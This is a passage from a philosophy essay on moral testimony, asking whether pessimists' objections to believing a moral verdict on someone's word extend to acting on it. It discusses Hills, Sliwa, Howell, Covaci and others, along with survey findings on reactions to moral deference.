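# Whether doubts about believing moral testimony extend to acting on it

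## What do pessimists about moral testimony object to?

Moral testimony is a statement that an act is right, wrong, permitted or required, made so that others can accept it on the speaker's word. Philosophers disagree about whether adults should rely on it. Pessimists hold that something is wrong with relying on moral testimony that is not wrong with relying on ordinary factual testimony, such as a weather report. Optimists hold that moral testimony is in principle no more problematic than any other kind. Most of the debate is about whether one may believe a moral view because somebody else holds it. But people usually ask moral questions because they have to act, and if the friend they ask judges better than they do, ignoring her may mean wronging someone. Whether an objection to believing on another's word is also an objection to acting on it depends on what the pessimists object to.

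Much of the literature starts from an example that Alison Hills, a leading pessimist, published in 2009. Eleanor likes eating meat but has lately noticed that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them further, she talks to a friend she knows to be reliable, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Even Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, grants that this "seems disturbing". By contrast, Brick (2024) notes in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity* that taking someone's word that it is raining seems just as good as looking out the window.

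Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, gives a similar example with a phone app in place of the friend. The app answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions, and Howell finds something wrong with using it even if its answers are true. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, points out that people who resist moral testimony think it important to work the matter out for themselves, in addition to doubting whether the source is reliable. A good account of pessimism has to explain why working it out for oneself should be important.

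### Pure and impure deference

Eleanor's friend might know things about slaughterhouses that Eleanor does not, perhaps because she grew up on a farm. Eleanor would then be relying on her partly for facts, and nobody objects to that. The philosopher Sarah McGrath therefore limits the complaint to pure moral deference, where one person relies on another for the moral judgment itself and not for facts.

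Davia and Palmira, in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, explain her restriction with two invented characters, John and Stephanie. John wants to give to whichever charity saves the most lives per dollar, and Stephanie, who works in the non-profit sector, tells him which one it is. This is impure deference, because she supplies a fact and he draws the moral conclusion. John also has to grade a paper by a student who has disrupted his class all semester. He fears that he will be too harsh, so he asks Stephanie what grade the paper deserves. Davia and Palmira count this as impure too, because the two agree about fair grading and Stephanie is just calmer. In their pure case, John slaps a man who has interpreted his question uncharitably at a colloquium, and his only defence is that Stephanie told him slapping was permissible in this situation.

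Howell divides the cases further into three kinds of deference, from least to most troubling. In *empirical* deference, one accepts a moral conclusion because the adviser knows more about the relevant facts, such as whether certain animals can suffer. In *derivative* deference, the adviser works from values one already has. For example, someone who believes in both honesty and honouring his parents asks his priest whether to lie when they ask if they were good parents, and the priest acts as a sort of moral calculator. Howell finds this somewhat troubling, and more so when the person asking does not know which of his values the priest is using. In *foundational* deference, which troubles Howell most, one asks the priest what is right or wrong in the first place and acquires a new value that does not follow from those one already had.

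It matters how "pure" deference is defined. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* counts deference as pure if the adviser knows no relevant non-moral fact that the other person lacks. By that test, John's question about the grade could be pure, and so could the question to the priest. Davia and Palmira also require the two people to be equals in what they call cognitive equipment, which rules out bias, tiredness and drink. They then explain the suspicion about pure deference as a suspicion about deferring to an equal. That may well be right about the slap. But an adviser who is one's equal in every relevant way is not a better judge, so their test excludes the hard question of what to do about better judges, which the looser test leaves open.

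### Is the knowledge missing, or only off limits?

Pessimists object to Eleanor's new belief even if her friend is right about meat and has nothing to teach her about farms. Robert Hopkins, who coined the labels "optimist" and "pessimist", divides pessimists by what they think is wrong with such a belief. On an *unavailability* view, the friend's word cannot give Eleanor moral knowledge. On an *unusability* view, it can, but some further norm forbids her to use it.

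Unavailability has faced strong objections. On its bluntest version, there is no moral knowledge to pass on. Hills replies that people who believed this ought to stop making moral judgements, whereas someone who refuses a friend's verdict wants to make her own. Another version treats moral knowledge as know-how, like the ability to ride a bicycle, which nobody learns by being told. Hills accepts that some moral knowledge is like that, such as knowing how to be kind without being patronising, but the claim that one should be kind is an ordinary proposition that a friend can pass on. She also rejects the idea that one cannot know a moral claim without access to the reasons it is true. One can understand "that remark was unkind" without knowing what made it unkind.

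A more serious worry is that moral experts are hard to identify. McGrath argues that we can check an adviser's moral record only by making moral judgements of our own. Sliwa answers that the same goes for eyesight and arithmetic. I can check your eyes only by using mine, or those of people I trust, and I still believe you when you tell me what you saw. Besides, if the lack of an independent check counts against trusting the friend, it counts equally against trusting Eleanor's own reflections. In *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, McShane (2019) argues more generally that all the major theories of how testimony makes a belief reasonable treat moral and non-moral testimony alike.

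Even if some unavailability view survived, it would not obviously settle what to do. Hills observes that testimony can be useful without transmitting knowledge, because it can pass on true beliefs or better justified ones. Someone trying not to wrong anybody needs a friend's verdict to be probably true, and whether it also counts as knowledge seems secondary.

Hopkins thinks unusability is the better option for pessimists, though he leaves open whether pessimism is correct. He proposes a norm that we must grasp for ourselves the moral reasons behind a moral view, which bare testimony does not enable us to do. Others have proposed related norms. Hills appeals to moral understanding, which means grasping why a moral claim is true well enough to explain it and to judge similar cases. She also appeals to moral worth, the credit an agent earns for a right action. Howell appeals to the character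 of the person who defers. These pessimists can admit that Eleanor now knows something true and important and still find fault with her.

### How strong is the objection?

In Sliwa's formulation, pessimists hold that for a mature moral agent "there is something wrong with relying on testimony" for moral beliefs, even from a source she knows to be reliable. "Something wrong" could mean a serious fault or a minor one.

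Howell says at the outset that deferring to moral testimony is not always wrong. He thinks normal adults should defer in emergencies when doing nothing would have dire consequences, and that a sociopath should often defer. Young children must defer to become moral agents, and Howell sees nothing bad about their doing so, even *pro tanto* (that is, even in a way other reasons could outweigh). He adds that when learning a moral fact without help would be burdensome, perhaps a person should almost always defer, because otherwise she is apt to do something impermissible. To contrast moral with factual testimony, he needs only the claim that it would have been better to get the moral knowledge without deferring. He is also inclined to place the fault in the agent rather than in the act of deferring, so his pessimism is an odd thing to cite to someone deciding whether to take advice now.

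Hills sounds stricter. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, cites her 2009 claim that ordinary adults have "strong reasons" not to take moral testimony on trust, even from an expert. He reads this as a sweeping view, although she adds in the same article that there are probably situations where one has most reason to defer. Her 2013 survey is milder, and compares people with imperfect moral understanding to people who cannot hold their drink. Some should practise moderation and will get better at it, while others will fail and should not try. Likewise, she writes, some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do, and then do it. She mentions Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at spotting all but the most blatant cases, as someone with good reason to trust others' judgement over his own. She concludes that trusting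 moral testimony is typically less than ideal but "not always morally unacceptable".

Knutzen defends this sort of position, which he calls *moderate pessimism*. He holds that pro tanto reasons support a standing presumption against moral deference. Circumstances can override this presumption without eliminating it, so a person who rightly defers may still feel some unease, just as a person who justifiably harms someone may still owe an apology. He thinks people should defer at once only when the matter is urgent, and otherwise suspend judgment and keep thinking.

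The difference between strong and moderate pessimism matters a good deal for action. A strong pessimist could tell Eleanor flatly not to defer, while a moderate one could only give her a reason against deferring. That reason may compete with the risk that she will do wrong if she doesn't defer.

### Sliwa's diagnosis

Optimists can accept that Eleanor's case is odd. Sliwa does, but she argues that moral testimony is not the cause, and she starts from examples of it that strike nobody as odd. Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask his richer parents for more money than hers. Anna, a journalist about to leave for a conflict zone, cannot decide whether not telling her family would be lying. Susan cannot tell whether her friends are teasing a new girl or bullying her. Each of them asks a friend and goes with the answer. Their questions need not be disguised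 requests for non-moral facts. Tom and Sara may know exactly how his parents would react and still be unsure whether asking is fair.

Hills answered such examples by arguing that taking moral *advice* differs from trusting testimony, because one scrutinises advice and uses it to guide one's own thinking. Sliwa rejects this distinction. Susan asks because she suspects that she is biased in favour of her friends, and the same bias could distort her scrutiny of the answer.

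Sliwa gives three separate explanations for why some cases of moral testimony seem so bad. The first is ignorance. Sam sees a child drowning, worries about his expensive suit, and phones a friend to ask what to do. It is appalling that he has to ask, but given that he does, phoning is the best thing he can do. Non-moral ignorance can look just as strange, as when someone asks a friend whether sense perception is reliable. The second is disagreement. Eleanor asks a friend about eating meat, which thoughtful people disagree about. Her friend may be reliable in general, but an equally reliable friend might have told her the opposite. Likewise, the owner of a possible Monet cannot settle whether it is real by believing one expert when the experts are split. The third is ulterior motive. Some people ask so that they can blame the adviser later, and Eleanor might be a self-conscious teenager who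 just wants to fit in.

Davia and Palmira object that controversy cannot fully explain the suspicion, because it would also be suspicious to take someone's word that torturing babies is wrong, which nobody disputes. They are right, but Sliwa can explain the baby case by the person's ignorance, and she does not need a single explanation for every case. A better test is a decent person asking, for decent reasons, a question whose answer is neither obvious nor controversial. Sliwa's everyday examples are roughly of this kind, and relying on testimony in them seems fine.

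A pessimist can still say that Sliwa's examples are the wrong ones. Tom, Sara and Susan ask partly because they suspect themselves of bias, so their deference is impure on the strict definition. They all already care about fairness, honesty or not being a bully, so Howell would call their deference derivative. Sliwa concedes that her examples involve applying norms the person already accepts, but she doubts that a sharp line separates learning to apply a norm from coming to accept one. She also thinks the trouble with picking up wholly new norms is that they are controversial, so a person who became a consequentialist on someone's say-so would not have a justified belief.

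Knutzen's example seems hardest for Sliwa to answer. Suppose someone tells you that hunting arctic foxes to extinction is wrong, and you believe it. Twenty years later you still believe it, and still only because you were told. That is disappointing in a way that relying for twenty years on someone's word about the foxes' mating habits is not. No ulterior motive is involved, and the claim is not bitterly disputed. Sliwa might reply that going two decades without seeing the reason is itself a kind of moral ignorance. Still, the fault seems to be that you never thought about it, which is close to what the pessimists were complaining about. The fault also lies in how you keep the belief, so someone who takes advice today because she must act today, and thinks it over next week, does not share it.

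Hills allows that Sliwa's factors explain part of the puzzle but says that philosophers still dispute whether they explain all of it. In her August 2026 talk *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, McGrath defended her own explanation, based on moral worth, against Sliwa and against a 2025 proposal by Williamson, who dismisses the unease about moral deference as a parochial taste for autonomy.

### What do non-philosophers think?

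Much depends on how these cases seem to people, and *Why don't we trust moral testimony?* (2019) reports a survey on the question. In October 2016, Andow surveyed 301 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. He randomly assigned each participant one kind of claim: that a painting is large, that an action is immoral, or that a painting is beautiful. Participants then judged two sources for the claim, a friend's word and firsthand experience. For each source, they rated whether it is legitimate to rely solely on it in forming an opinion, and whether someone who did so would know. The average ratings, on scales from −100 to 100, were as follows.

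| Question | Painting is large | Action is immoral | Painting is beautiful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate to rely on a friend? | −1.4 | −31.6 | −48.4 |
| Legitimate to rely on firsthand experience? | 46.8 | 30.9 | 56.1 |
| Knowledge from a friend? | 46.9 | −22.0 | −38.1 |
| Knowledge from firsthand experience? | 45.9 | 37.2 | 52.7 |

The contrast is sharpest for knowledge. A friend's word scored as well as seeing for oneself when the question was the size of a painting, but 59 points lower when it was the morality of an action. The results for legitimacy are less clear, because participants were lukewarm about relying solely on a friend even for the size of a painting. Moral ratings were lower overall, but the extra penalty for moral claims was not statistically significant.

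Andow notes that his participants doubted that testimony gives moral knowledge, which is awkward for pessimists such as Hills, who think that it can and that the problem is something else. The results partly support Sliwa. Participants thought disagreement and deception were more common about morality than about size, and each of these perceptions statistically accounted for a little over a third of the difference in the legitimacy ratings for a friend's word (the two shares overlap, so they cannot be added together). Neither accounted for the difference in knowledge.

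Andow warns that he used a narrow range of claims. Another problem is that his moral question was about "a particular action" and gave no details. A participant might reasonably imagine that the friend had seen the action and she had not. Her deference would then not be pure.

Brick's two experiments use Eleanor herself. In one, 451 recruits rated their feelings about her on a five-point scale. She averaged 2.86 when she took her friend's word and 3.60 when she thought the matter through and reached the same conclusion. In the other, 901 recruits used a seven-point scale, and the averages were 4.11 and 4.81. That experiment also included a case in which Eleanor wanted to know how to cook meat, and there she averaged 4.94 whether she took her friend's word or looked into it herself. The contrast between moral and ordinary testimony therefore shows up again, but the midpoints of the scales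 were 3 and 4, so people felt roughly neutral about Eleanor when she deferred on the moral question. They thought less of her than when she reflected, which fits a mild pessimism much better than a severe one.

Brick also changed the story's ending. Hills's Eleanor only comes to believe that eating meat is wrong, while Brick's becomes a vegetarian. Brick made the change because pessimists mostly discuss the actions that follow from deference when they explain what is wrong with it. The ratings therefore cannot show whether people objected to what Eleanor believed or to what she did about it. Davia and Palmira also mix belief with action. They define the suspicious practice as *forming beliefs* on expert testimony alone, but illustrate it with a slap. Knutzen describes the key question of the literature as one about believing, and Howell says that his concern is belief. But a person can give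 up meat on a friend's word while undecided about whether eating it is wrong, and an objection to Eleanor's belief does not by itself apply to that person.

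## How does acting on a moral verdict differ from believing it?

*Belief deference* means forming or keeping a moral belief because another person holds or states it. *Action deference* means acting in line with another person's moral verdict because of that verdict, whether or not one believes it. Someone who gives up meat on a friend's word, while still undecided about whether eating it is wrong, defers only in action. Howell calls these "doxastic" and "active" deference, and stresses that belief deference depends partly on what sustains the belief. If a friend's remark starts me thinking and I come to see the reason for myself, I am no longer deferring to her. I can also defer without being told anything. I could read my friend's belief off a brain scan, or recover from amnesia and defer to what I used to think.

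Howell illustrates action deference with clothes. He has a shaky sense of style, so he might ask his wife which shirt looks best on him and wear the one she recommends. He acts as though she is right without forming a view about whether she is. He finds this harmless, although he thinks it would be strange for him to assert that plaid looks great on plaid if he can't see it. But in moral matters, he thinks it plausible that something is wrong with deferring in action too. He doesn't argue for this, because his paper is about belief.

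Howell's example of a man who lets his wife choose his shirt matters more than Howell suggests. If he is right about it, then in matters of taste it is odd to defer in belief but fine to defer in action. An objection to believing is therefore not automatically an objection to acting, and anyone who thinks it is one in morals needs to explain why morals are different. One obvious difference is that more is at stake, but that seems to favor deferring in action. If the man may defer when a mistake would do him very little harm, it is strange to object to deferring when a mistake would wrong somebody and the adviser is less likely to make it. Perhaps we expect people's moral actions to express who they are and don't expect this of their shirts, though some people expect it of shirts too.

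### Trust and reliance

Pearlman and Williams (2022), in *Why You Ought to Defer*, define the two kinds of deference more carefully. They defend a duty to defer to members of marginalised groups about their own experience. The speakers in their cases know relevant facts that the listener lacks, so the deference is impure, but the definitions work just as well for pure deference.

On their account, someone defers in belief when she accepts a speaker's assurance that a claim is true and believes it because she trusts him. Trusting him involves more than treating his statement as evidence. He vouches for the claim, much as if he were making a promise, and she can feel betrayed if it turns out to be false. She also regards the matter as settled, so she doesn't seek second opinions, though she may change her mind if something new comes up. Someone defers in action when she acts "in accordance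 with and in response to" what the speaker told her. This requires her to rely on him, but not to trust or believe him.

Marušić (2017) argues in *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* that reliance consists in action and trust consists in belief, so different reasons bear on them. We rely on people when we have reasons that show it is worthwhile, but we do not trust people for that kind of reason. If your aunt offered you a thousand pounds to follow your brother's moral advice for a week, you could follow it, but the money would not make you believe him.

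Pearlman and Williams illustrate reliance without trust with a game about disarming a bomb. You can see the bomb, but your teammates can see only a complicated manual. In earlier games, they often gave you wrong instructions because they missed details. With two seconds left, they tell you to press the red button. You may reasonably doubt that this is the right button, but you have to rely on them to have any chance of winning, so you press it.

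The game shows that it can be sensible to rely on someone you don't believe, but it is an easy case because the question is not a moral one and you are sure to lose if you do nothing. Someone who asks a friend whether to report a colleague's misconduct can usually rely on her own verdict instead. To rely on the friend's, she needs some reason to think it is more likely to be right than hers, whereas in the game a guess only has to be better than nothing.

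Action deference depends on practical reasons, so other reasons can outweigh the one that the advice provides. Pearlman and Williams imagine a man who has been told by a woman never to touch women without their explicit consent. He is still deferring to her even if he grabs a woman who is about to fall off a cliff. They also think that action deference comes in degrees, while belief is all or nothing. For example, Eleanor could give up meat at home but still eat it when her hosts serve it.

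### Does acting collapse into believing?

Pearlman and Williams raise a worry about their own distinction. "Never do this" is easy to follow, but someone who hears "generally do this" has to work out when the advice applies. She may try it out or look into the matter, and it seems she will eventually either believe the advice or decide it was mistaken. Action deference would then just be a stage in forming one's own view.

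They reply that this might happen but doesn't have to. In one of their examples, a man hears that he should not comment on his female colleagues' appearance. He is not convinced that such comments are always wrong, but he follows the advice out of self-preservation, and he could do so until he retires without coming across a good reason to do otherwise. They also imagine someone so agnostic by temperament that he cannot fully believe any testimony or evidence, but who still acts on what people tell him.

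This answers the worry, but the male colleague is a poor example of action deference. If he keeps quiet only to protect himself, he would do so even if he thought the advice was silly, as long as he feared a complaint. Pearlman and Williams's definition counts him as deferring because he acts in response to what he heard, but he isn't acting because of the verdict that such comments are wrong. A better example is a man who keeps quiet because he thinks the women in his office are better judges of these remarks than he is. He too might stay unconvinced for years, though one can ask whether he can coherently think that and still not believe them.

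### Four combinations

A person who hears a moral verdict can believe it or not and act on it or not, which gives four combinations. The café owner and the grandmother in the examples below come from Pearlman and Williams, and the soldier comes from Covaci's *Against Moral Deference* (2019). The last example is Jones's Peter, who is bad at spotting sexism.

| Believes the verdict? | Acts on it? | Example |
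| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | A nonbinary customer tells a café owner that the mermaid on her all-gender bathroom sign is offensive. She believes it and takes the sign down. |
| Yes | No | A man believes an activist who says that people should challenge their relatives' racist remarks. At Christmas his ninety-year-old grandmother makes one, and he lets it pass. |
| No | Yes | Tamara, a soldier, takes prisoners on her general's orders because she trusts his expertise. She forms no view about whether it is permissible. |
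| No | No | Peter's housemates reject several men who want to move in, because they find them sexist. Peter can't see it, and he moves out instead of taking their word for it. |

The case of Peter started a dispute about how closely belief and action are connected. His house was a cooperative that admitted new members only by unanimous vote, and Jones argued that he should have accepted the women's judgment and acted on it. In a review of her paper, Wiland (1999) objected that accepting it would not have settled what to do. Peter could have agreed that the men were sexist and still preferred to live in a house that decided by majority vote. Wiland then describes a case he thinks is more relevant, in which Peter lives in a majority-vote house. A housemate he trusts tells him that an applicant seemed a bit sexist and that it would be wisest to pass him over, so Peter votes no. According to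 Wiland, he is trusting her judgment "about what to do, not what to believe".

Jones (1999) replied that Peter left the original house because he wanted no part in unjust decisions. If he had believed the women, he would not have thought the decisions unjust, and he would have stayed. She says that accepting moral testimony leads to action, given the right background of values and desires.

Wiland's case is less clear-cut than he needs, because Peter is partly relying on the housemate to predict how much trouble the applicant would cause. But Wiland is right that a moral belief often leaves open what to do, and Jones is right that people who come to believe something is wrong often behave differently as a result. An objection to belief deference will therefore often count indirectly against what people do, because it counts against the belief they are acting on. It won't count in this way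 against Tamara, who has no such belief.

Peter's case also shows that, apart from any question of trust, belief and action differ in the options they leave us. Pearlman and Williams cite Matheson, McElreath and Nobis, who point out that we can believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgment, but we can only do something or not do it. Knutzen's advice to suspend judgment when nothing is urgent is therefore easier to follow for beliefs than for actions. Peter could have suspended judgment about the applicants for as long as he liked, but meanwhile he would have been either living in the house or not.

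### Threats, compromises and persuasion

People often do what someone else thinks is right without deferring to that person. Tamara's case is ambiguous in this respect, because soldiers also follow orders to avoid punishment. To find out which it is, we can ask what she would do if nobody could punish her. If she would let the prisoners go, she was obeying under threat. If she would still hold them, because the general knows better than she does whom it is right to detain, she was deferring. (She might also think that generals are entitled to obedience however badly they judge, which is different again.)

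Compromise is also different. Imagine a couple who disagree about whether it is wrong to feed their children meat. They agree to serve none at home and to let the grandparents serve what they like. Neither thinks this arrangement is best, and each accepts it because of what the other thinks, but not because the other is likely to be right. They might have made the same deal even if each had thought the other a hopeless judge of moral questions, since they both have a say in how to raise the children.

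The line between deference and persuasion is harder to draw. If Eleanor's friend explains what is wrong with killing animals for food, and Eleanor stops eating meat for that reason, she has been thinking for herself with some help. Hills accepts this kind of advice. Covaci adds that being persuaded requires seeing how the reasons support the conclusion, not just hearing them. Someone who can recite an argument against eating meat but follows its conclusion only because her friend endorses it is still deferring.

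Covaci reserves "deference" for cases where the adviser's expertise is the only explanation for what the person believes or does. This gives clear examples, but people often follow only part of an argument and rely on the adviser for the rest. Covaci handles such cases by asking, as Wiland does in later work, whether the testimony made the difference. Eleanor may have had her own doubts about meat for years, but if she would have gone on eating it without her friend's verdict, it is fair to say she deferred.

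### Three possible answers

Pessimism about moral belief could extend fully to action, extend in a weakened form, or stop at belief.

If doubts about believing moral testimony extend fully to acting on it, the same objection applies to both with equal force. Covaci's pessimism explicitly covers both. She argues that repeated moral deference is pro tanto bad because it replaces practical deliberation, a capacity we need to exercise and develop. A defender of full extension has to show that the fault remains when someone acts on a verdict without believing it. Covaci's argument looks promising here, because someone who does whatever an app tells her gets little practice at deliberating, whether or not she believes the app. The defender also has to show that the risk to other people doesn't affect the strength of the objection. That will be harder, because wrong actions often hurt people, while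 a false moral belief may never hurt anybody if the person who holds it doesn't act on it.

On the weakened view, there is some reason not to act on another person's moral verdict, but it is more easily outweighed than the reason not to believe the verdict. Knutzen's moderate pessimism could take this form, since he says refusing to defer to someone better placed to judge can be "unjustified recklessness". A defender of this view has to identify a reason that still applies to someone like Tamara and explain why it is weaker for actions than for beliefs.

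A reason for doubting moral testimony extends to acting on it only if it is also a reason against acting. Howell suggests early in his paper that something is wrong with acting on others' moral verdicts, but he later finds it implausible that the act of deferring is problematic or that the resulting actions are deficient. He faults the person instead, so he may not have given a reason against acting.

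If pessimism applies only to belief, then what is wrong with deferring in belief must depend on something that is absent when a person acts on testimony without believing it. Lewis (2025) offers a possible example in *Moral deference and morally worthy attitudes*. He argues that someone who defers about a moral claim takes it fully on trust, and so tends not to guard against believing it falsely or without enough justification. This puts her in a bad position to develop what he calls morally worthy attitudes, which are non-cognitive attitudes that deserve credit in the way some right actions do. But a person who follows advice while still doubting it has not taken it fully on trust. She may be as alert to mistakes as before, in which case Lewis's objection does not apply to her.

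The risk to others does not settle the matter in favour of this third answer. Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* (2014) that we must minimise the risk of doing wrong when other things are equal, and that this sometimes requires us to defer to a moral expert. He adds, in a line Pearlman and Williams quote, that we should act on moral judgments based on deference even if they are "epistemically suspicious". This may well be a powerful reason to do what a better judge says. But there could still be a reason against doing so that is outweighed, as the weakened view holds. To show that pessimism stops at belief, one would have to show that when Eleanor gives up meat on her friend's word, still unconvinced, she has no reason at all to wish she had decided some other way.

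## Do the objections based on character and independence apply to action too?

Eleanor might have been right to follow her friend and still have reason to wish she had reached her decision some other way. Similarly, someone who can't swim should fetch the lifeguard instead of jumping in after a drowning child, but he may still wish he had learned to swim. So it matters whether an objection to deference is to a particular act, a person or a habit. If the fault is in the person or the habit, Eleanor has something to work on, but she may still have to defer today.

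An objection stated for beliefs applies to action too if it still makes sense when Eleanor gives up meat unconvinced.

### Virtue

Howell thinks of a virtue as a settled disposition to act, feel and believe in certain ways. A generous person gives, enjoys giving and has a sense of when to give, and each of these reinforces the others. A belief from his imaginary app, Google Morals, comes without any of these. Someone who learns from the app that she ought to give more to the poor may not want to, and may feel only a pang of loss when she does. She may not know what to do in slightly different cases, or notice that the new belief conflicts with her older ones.

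Howell invents several characters to show what is missing. Urkel knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions, so he asks the app whether causing unnecessary pain is bad and works out the rest himself. Ursula has no theories and explains herself badly, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Howell finds something admirable in her that Urkel lacks, although she would fail most of Hills's tests for moral understanding. Gary has intuitions but doesn't trust them, so he asks the app about every moral question and follows its answers.

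Much of this carries over to action. Howell says that acting out of deference bypasses a person's character. When Gary gives to charity because the app told him to, his gift shows that he wants to do right, but it doesn't show generosity. If he doubts the app's answer and gives anyway, he is even further from generosity, because he isn't sure that he ought to give. But the worry about conflicting beliefs disappears, since he has no new belief.

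But none of this gives Gary a reason to keep his money. He would be no more generous if he kept it, and the poor would have less. This fits Howell's view that the fault is in the agent.

Another doubt is whether deference causes the fault. Covaci points out that if she bakes a terrible cake, we learn something about her but nothing about baking. Likewise, if Urkel has to ask whether pain is bad, the fault was there before he asked. She thinks ordinary people who ask a friend because they care about the answer will try to fit it with their other beliefs. And people who reason alone are often unmoved by their own conclusions. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, adds that a perfectly wise person would not rely on gut feelings she can't explain, yet we don't normally think it improper to do so. A person can therefore fall short of the ideal without doing anything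 she shouldn't.

Knutzen's more basic objection is that we need to know whether there is good reason to defer before we can say what a virtuous person would do. Similarly, a shopkeeper is right to give a child the correct change because it is fair, not because a virtuous person would do it. So if Eleanor ought to defer, deferring may be the virtuous thing to do.

Howell's account is more convincing about habits. Someone who lets an app decide every gift may never become generous. But even then, acting on a verdict might do less damage than believing it. Howell observes that we try to make children good by encouraging some behaviour and discouraging the rest, hoping that the right feelings follow, rather than by telling them moral truths. If that also works for adults, a year without meat might do more for Eleanor's feelings about animals than a year of believing, on her friend's word, that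 eating them is wrong.

### Emotion

Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony: Once More With Feeling*, imagines that you are on your way to a boxing match. A friend tells you that the stadium is on 21st Street, and you believe her. Then she tells you that watching boxing is wrong, and you believe that too and go back to your hotel. Only the second act of deference seems odd. According to Fletcher, this is because moral sentiments, such as anger, guilt and resentment, are hard to form on somebody's word alone. If your friend is interrupted just after saying that her cousin did something immoral, you can hardly resent him, because you don't know what he did. And if you have always thought the death penalty permissible, and change your mind only because someone you trust disagrees, executions will probably make you no angrier than before.

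Fletcher argues that this is a problem on several theories of what moral judgments are. If these judgments consist at least partly of moral sentiments, a person who defers has hardly made one. If they are beliefs about which sentiments are fitting, she can make the judgment, but she then lacks a feeling she thinks is fitting. He finds the same problem when people defer about beauty or what is ultimately good for them.

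But you don't need any feelings about boxing to walk back to your hotel. Fletcher quotes Kant, who held that a hundred people praising a poem could not make someone find it beautiful, but allowed that the person might act as if he liked it. If you go back to the hotel unconvinced, you have no new belief for your feelings to clash with. Fletcher's argument therefore doesn't extend to action, and he doesn't mean it to. He presents it as an account of what is psychologically odd about forming moral judgments through deference.

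Enoch defends moral deference, but he explains why it seems fishy in a similar way. According to Fileva, he thinks we expect a moral judgment to be an emotional achievement as well as an intellectual one. We want people to respond to whatever makes an act wrong, such as the pain it causes, and not just to the fact that it is wrong. This is easier to extend to action, because we also want people to help others out of sympathy. But a lack of sympathy is another fault in the person. Howell describes a psychopath who becomes good at preventing needless suffering because he knows that preventing it is good, but who remains indifferent to the suffering itself. Something is wrong with him, but it would be perverse to ask him to stop preventing suffering.

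Fileva doubts that we demand emotion even for belief. Someone can judge that a disaster in a distant country is terrible without being distraught about it, and nobody thinks he has formed his opinion improperly. A practical worry remains. Fletcher says that we tend to regard deferential moral judgments as half-hearted and easily overturned. If they are, someone who gave up meat without any feelings about animals may give in more readily than others when offered it at a barbecue. That is a good reason to expect lapses, but not a reason for her to eat meat now.

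### Authenticity

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen traces the unease about moral deference to an ideal of authenticity, which he describes as harmony between a person's inner and outer sides. Brick designed her experiments to test this. Participants rated how they felt about Eleanor and whether she was "being true to herself". On the second question, she averaged 3.82 on a five-point scale when she thought the matter through and 2.50 when she deferred. This difference statistically accounted for nearly three-quarters of the drop in how favorably participants felt about her. In the second experiment, which used a seven-point scale, she averaged 3.59 when she deferred about the ethics of eating meat and 4.85 when she deferred about how to cook it.

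Those results fit Mogensen's explanation but don't establish it. The same people gave both ratings, one straight after the other, and may have called Eleanor untrue to herself because they already disliked what she had done.

Unlike Fletcher's argument, this one concerns conduct from the beginning. An authentic person's actions express what she believes, feels and values. Eleanor's vegetarianism at least expresses a belief of hers if she comes to believe her friend, but not if she remains unconvinced. The objection is therefore at least as strong for action as for belief, and it applies to a single act.

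How much authentic behaviour matters depends on the situation. Covaci discusses Knut Skarsaune's argument about a city where people consult a highly reliable Google Morals before every interaction. They treat each other fairly, but something seems to be missing because their behaviour doesn't reveal what they themselves think or care about. Skarsaune holds that authentic behaviour can be worth some risk of being wronged, but only between people who are close and when the stakes are low or moderate. With strangers and high stakes, he thinks we would rather they deferred. That seems about right. A woman might prefer her husband's own clumsy apology to a better one suggested by an app, but a defendant would hardly prefer a sentence that reflected the judge's own feelings to a fairer one.

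Even among friends, deferring need not be inauthentic. Covaci says it can express a sincere wish to do the right thing, and that people can defer openly. She imagines Robert, who grew up in a sexist family and is trying to change. He takes his friend Lisa's word that harassing women is wrong no matter how they dress, though he doesn't see why. Covaci can't see what good it would do for him to express his old views instead.

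Brick suggests that people may object to a *poser*, someone who passes off another person's opinion as her own. If that is the objection, acting on testimony without believing it may be the better way to defer. A woman who repeats her sister's verdict as if she had worked it out herself might be posing, but she isn't if she says, "I don't see it myself, but my sister is usually right about these things."

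Fileva thinks authenticity matters only once we have met our moral obligations. This may be too strict, since people seem willing to put up with small wrongs from friends who are being themselves. But if serious wrongs always override authenticity, it gives Eleanor only a weak reason not to act on her friend's word. Mogensen himself doubts that the ideal of authenticity survives scrutiny.

### Practice in deciding

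Covaci directs her own objection at habits. Her example is John, a kind man who tries to do the right thing but often needs help. Sometimes he asks which considerations are relevant, sometimes how to weigh them, and sometimes he simply adopts a friend's verdict. Each of these occasions may be harmless, but Covaci thinks that there is something wrong with the pattern. Her argument goes as follows:

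1. It is pro tanto bad to interfere with something valuable.
2. It is valuable to exercise and develop one's capacity for practical deliberation.
3. Repeated moral deference interferes with this.
4. So repeated moral deference is pro tanto bad.

Covaci uses "practical deliberation" to mean thinking about what to do, which includes finding the relevant considerations, weighing them and imagining how each option would turn out. The capacity is useful because a good adviser won't always be available. She also thinks people value it for more than its results. She suspects that most people would refuse a pill that gave them the same answers as deliberation, because they want to shape their own aims and commitments.

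The argument applies directly to action, since practical deliberation is about what to do. Its application to belief does need defending, and Covaci considers the objection that practical deliberation might not matter for moral beliefs.

But a person who acts on a verdict without believing it can go on deliberating. Eleanor could work through the ethics of eating meat, conclude that it is permissible, and still follow her friend's verdict because her friend is a better judge of these things. Covaci divides responding to reasons into recognising them and using them to choose, and Eleanor would be practising only the first. She would be like a learner driver who says what she would do at each junction while the instructor drives. She would learn something that way, though probably less than by driving. Eleanor might also stop deliberating if her conclusions never affected what she did.

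Covaci accepts that deferring once is very unlikely to do this kind of damage. A person who worries about losing the capacity can also choose when to exercise it. She could decide for herself whether to tell a friend that he sings badly, but ask someone wiser whether to report him to the police.

### Thinking together

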